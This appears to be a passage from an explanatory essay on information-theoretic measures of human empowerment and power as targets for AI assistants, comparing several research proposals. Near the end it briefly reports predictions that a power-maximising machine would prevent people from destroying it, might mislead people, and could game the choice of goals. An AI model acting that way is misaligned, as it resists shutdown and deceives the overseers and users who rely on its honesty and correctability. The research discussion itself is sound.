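The harm a swap does therefore depends on the chance to learn the new arrangement. With two buttons, one working press is enough to discover the swap, but someone who has only one press can't use what they learn. A typist with a scrambled keyboard can find all 26 letters by trying 25 keys, but typing fluently again takes much longer.

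If someone rewires the buttons at random before every press, the person pressing them can't learn what each button does. Empowerment falls to zero, as it did for the agent that couldn't tell the two rooms apart. Goal revelation also falls to zero, and the person attains their goal 45% of the time whatever they do. Empowerment falls when the wiring is unpredictable, but not when the wiring is reliable and the person misunderstands it.

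Individual power can reflect the misunderstanding because it includes a model of what people know and how they act. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) uses an earlier version of the measure, which models people as expecting the worst response that a machine has not ruled out. A machine that maximises this measure has a reason to label its buttons properly and to promise how it will respond.

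### How often the measures agree

The switches and the swapped buttons are deliberately extreme. To see what happens in ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 starting states. In every state, a person had eight actions, each leading to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. Any outcome could be the person's goal, and they always chose the action most likely to achieve it.

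On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the minimum B 0.274 bits. Individual power averaged 1.228 bits, more than twice the empowerment. In about a third of the states, two goals required the same action, so an observer could not tell them apart.

The same state ranked best on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and on both goal revelation and B in 41.8%. B ranks states in the same order as individual power here, so the state where people's behaviour revealed most about their goals was often not the one where they could best attain them.

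Two random picks from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so this level of agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest by comparing it to a coin flip. On average, the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

But the simulation makes agreement between the measures more likely, because every outcome is something the person might want and the person knows what each action does. Agreement also fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew. In a rich environment with many irrelevant details, the measures could differ far more.

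### Preparedness as a defence

Supporters of empowerment can reply that these examples test it on a task it was not designed for. Empowerment is meant to measure how prepared an agent is for goals it doesn't have yet, as in the corkscrew example from Salge and colleagues.

The defence is strongest when the agent could come to want any outcome. Suppose the patient will want exactly one thing tomorrow, and is equally likely to want any of the 1,024 colours, the painkiller or the visitor. The dial will provide it in 1,024 cases out of 1,026. This is the situation in which Kreps's measure of flexibility agrees with empowerment. But if there is only a 1% chance that the patient will want a colour, the dial will provide what the patient wants 1% of the time and the buttons 99%.

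A theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) has a similar condition. An assistant that maximises a person's *effective empowerment*, the information that their actual actions carry about future states, guarantees a minimum for the person's average expected reward over a sufficiently long horizon. But the proof assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, and that they can eventually reach every state. The first assumption fails for the wallpaper, and for most details of the world that people never think about.

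Preparedness is also little help once a goal is known. Salge and colleagues themselves call it a "clear contraindication" if someone wants an agent to reach a state with low empowerment, because an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out that state. For example, a patient under anaesthetic has zero empowerment, so a patient who maximised empowerment over a one-hour horizon would refuse a necessary operation.

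### Goal-directed empowerment

Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, offer a repair for agents that have a goal. They keep the usual maximisation but allow only action probabilities that do well enough by the goal:

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{goal}}(r) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S\,|\,r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a p(a)\,Q(r,a) \ge \bar{Q}.$$

Q(r, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts in state r, takes the action sequence a, and then acts as well as possible. The threshold $\bar{Q}$ is the minimum average Q that the sequences must have. Catenacci Volpi and Polani calculate the result by modifying the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm so that it also gives more weight to sequences with a high Q, by an amount that depends on a number μ. When μ is zero, the result is ordinary empowerment, and when μ is very large, only the best sequences for the goal remain.

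Goal-directed empowerment was tested on grids where the agent loses one point for each step until it reaches a goal cell. On a nine-by-nine grid, where moves sometimes slipped sideways, two-step empowerment averaged 1.93 bits when the agent ignored the goal. As μ rose, giving the goal more weight, the average fell towards zero. Even with a very high μ, a few cells still had about 0.4 bits, because several routes from them were equally good. Goal-directed empowerment therefore measures how much choice an agent still has once it is committed to scoring well.

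An agent that follows this score alone may not reach its goal, because the score counts sufficiently good options whether or not the agent uses them. Catenacci Volpi and Polani therefore defined a way of acting that combines the score with the expected reward.

On a grid where the shortest route to the goal ran through a narrow tunnel, an agent with μ set to 0.03 stopped at the entrance. It took neither the tunnel, where it would have had few options, nor the longer route. With μ at 0.04, it stopped one step inside the tunnel, and at 0.17 it went through and reached the goal. An agent that gives too much weight to keeping its options open may therefore never reach its goal.

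Such caution might help if goals change. On another grid, an agent with a low μ took a longer, more open route around a tunnel, while a second agent took the shortest route through it. After five to eight steps, the goal moved to a random place. Over 10,000 simulations for each delay, the cautious agent did no worse after the move than the other one, and perhaps slightly better. This only modestly supports the idea that caution prepares an agent for change, because the comparison counts only the steps after the goal moves. It leaves out the extra steps the longer route takes when the goal stays where it is.

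With two goals, the agent kept to a central path that led towards both and put off choosing between them as long as it could. Its choice then depended on μ. With μ at 6.7, it accepted a penalty to avoid an area where one move in five slipped sideways. With μ at 10.2, it crossed that area and avoided the penalty.

Goal-directed empowerment does not solve the problem of the dial, because it excludes options that would harm the goal but keeps those that make no difference to it. Suppose the patient with both the dial and the buttons wants a painkiller. Only one button meets that goal, so the buttons contribute nothing to goal-directed empowerment. But the patient can choose any colour and still press that button, so the dial contributes its full 10 bits.

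### Judging and protecting someone else's freedom

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes that artificial assistants help people by increasing their empowerment, or ability to affect their environment, so that the assistants don't have to infer people's goals. This avoids one kind of paternalism, in which a helper decides what is good for someone and steers them towards it. But it can also leave people with plenty of influence over things they don't care about, as the switches and doors show.

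Heitzig and Potham describe other differences between protecting empowerment and protecting individual power. A machine that maximises a person's empowerment would offer as many options as possible, but people make more mistakes with a long menu. In their model, the best menu length is about $(e^{\beta} - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$, where β measures how reliably the person picks the option they want. If β is 3 and ζ is 2, that is 19 options. In another example, a person gives the wrong command one time in ten. A machine that protects individual power would ask for one confirmation before acting, while one that maximises empowerment would have no reason to.

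Individual power also has dangers as a target. Someone has to list the person's possible goals and model how the person would pursue them, and errors in either can hide a real loss of power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a machine could game the choice of goals. Heitzig and Potham expect that a machine maximising their overall measure of human power would usually let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it. The machine might also mislead people about each other if false beliefs helped them reach more of their goals.

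Any measure of one person's options also leaves out what happens to everyone else. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) that an assistant maximising one person's empowerment can reduce a bystander's. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite this happening in 27% to 56% of the generated environments.

Someone who wants to monitor other people's power can start with records of what they tried to do and what happened. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a second minimum for goal revelation from two figures. P is the share of attempts in which people reach the goal they are pursuing, and K is the average number of goals that each path satisfies, intended or not:

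$$I(G;\xi) \ge P\log_2\frac{P}{K/N} + (1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{1-K/N}.$$

With four goals, a success rate of 80% and one goal satisfied per path, the minimum is 0.96 bits. But the formula still gives 0.42 bits if the system always satisfies one of the three goals the person was not pursuing. A monitor therefore has to check that P is higher than K/N, the success rate expected by chance.

A care home could raise its residents' empowerment by installing dials that change the wallpaper while locking the doors, so a high score should not reassure an inspector. A low score is more informative because empowerment limits how well people can attain different goals. If a resident has four possible goals that exclude one another and zero empowerment, the average chance of attaining each goal can't exceed 25%. With half a bit of empowerment, it can't exceed about 65%. These limits apply only to goals that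 concern the outcomes included in the calculation, so a score based only on what residents sense can't show whether their wills will be carried out after they die.

The limits also apply to the average over all the goals, not to the particular goal a resident has. A resident with zero empowerment may get exactly what they want every day because the staff have guessed correctly. If the resident starts to want something else, nothing they do will bring it about.
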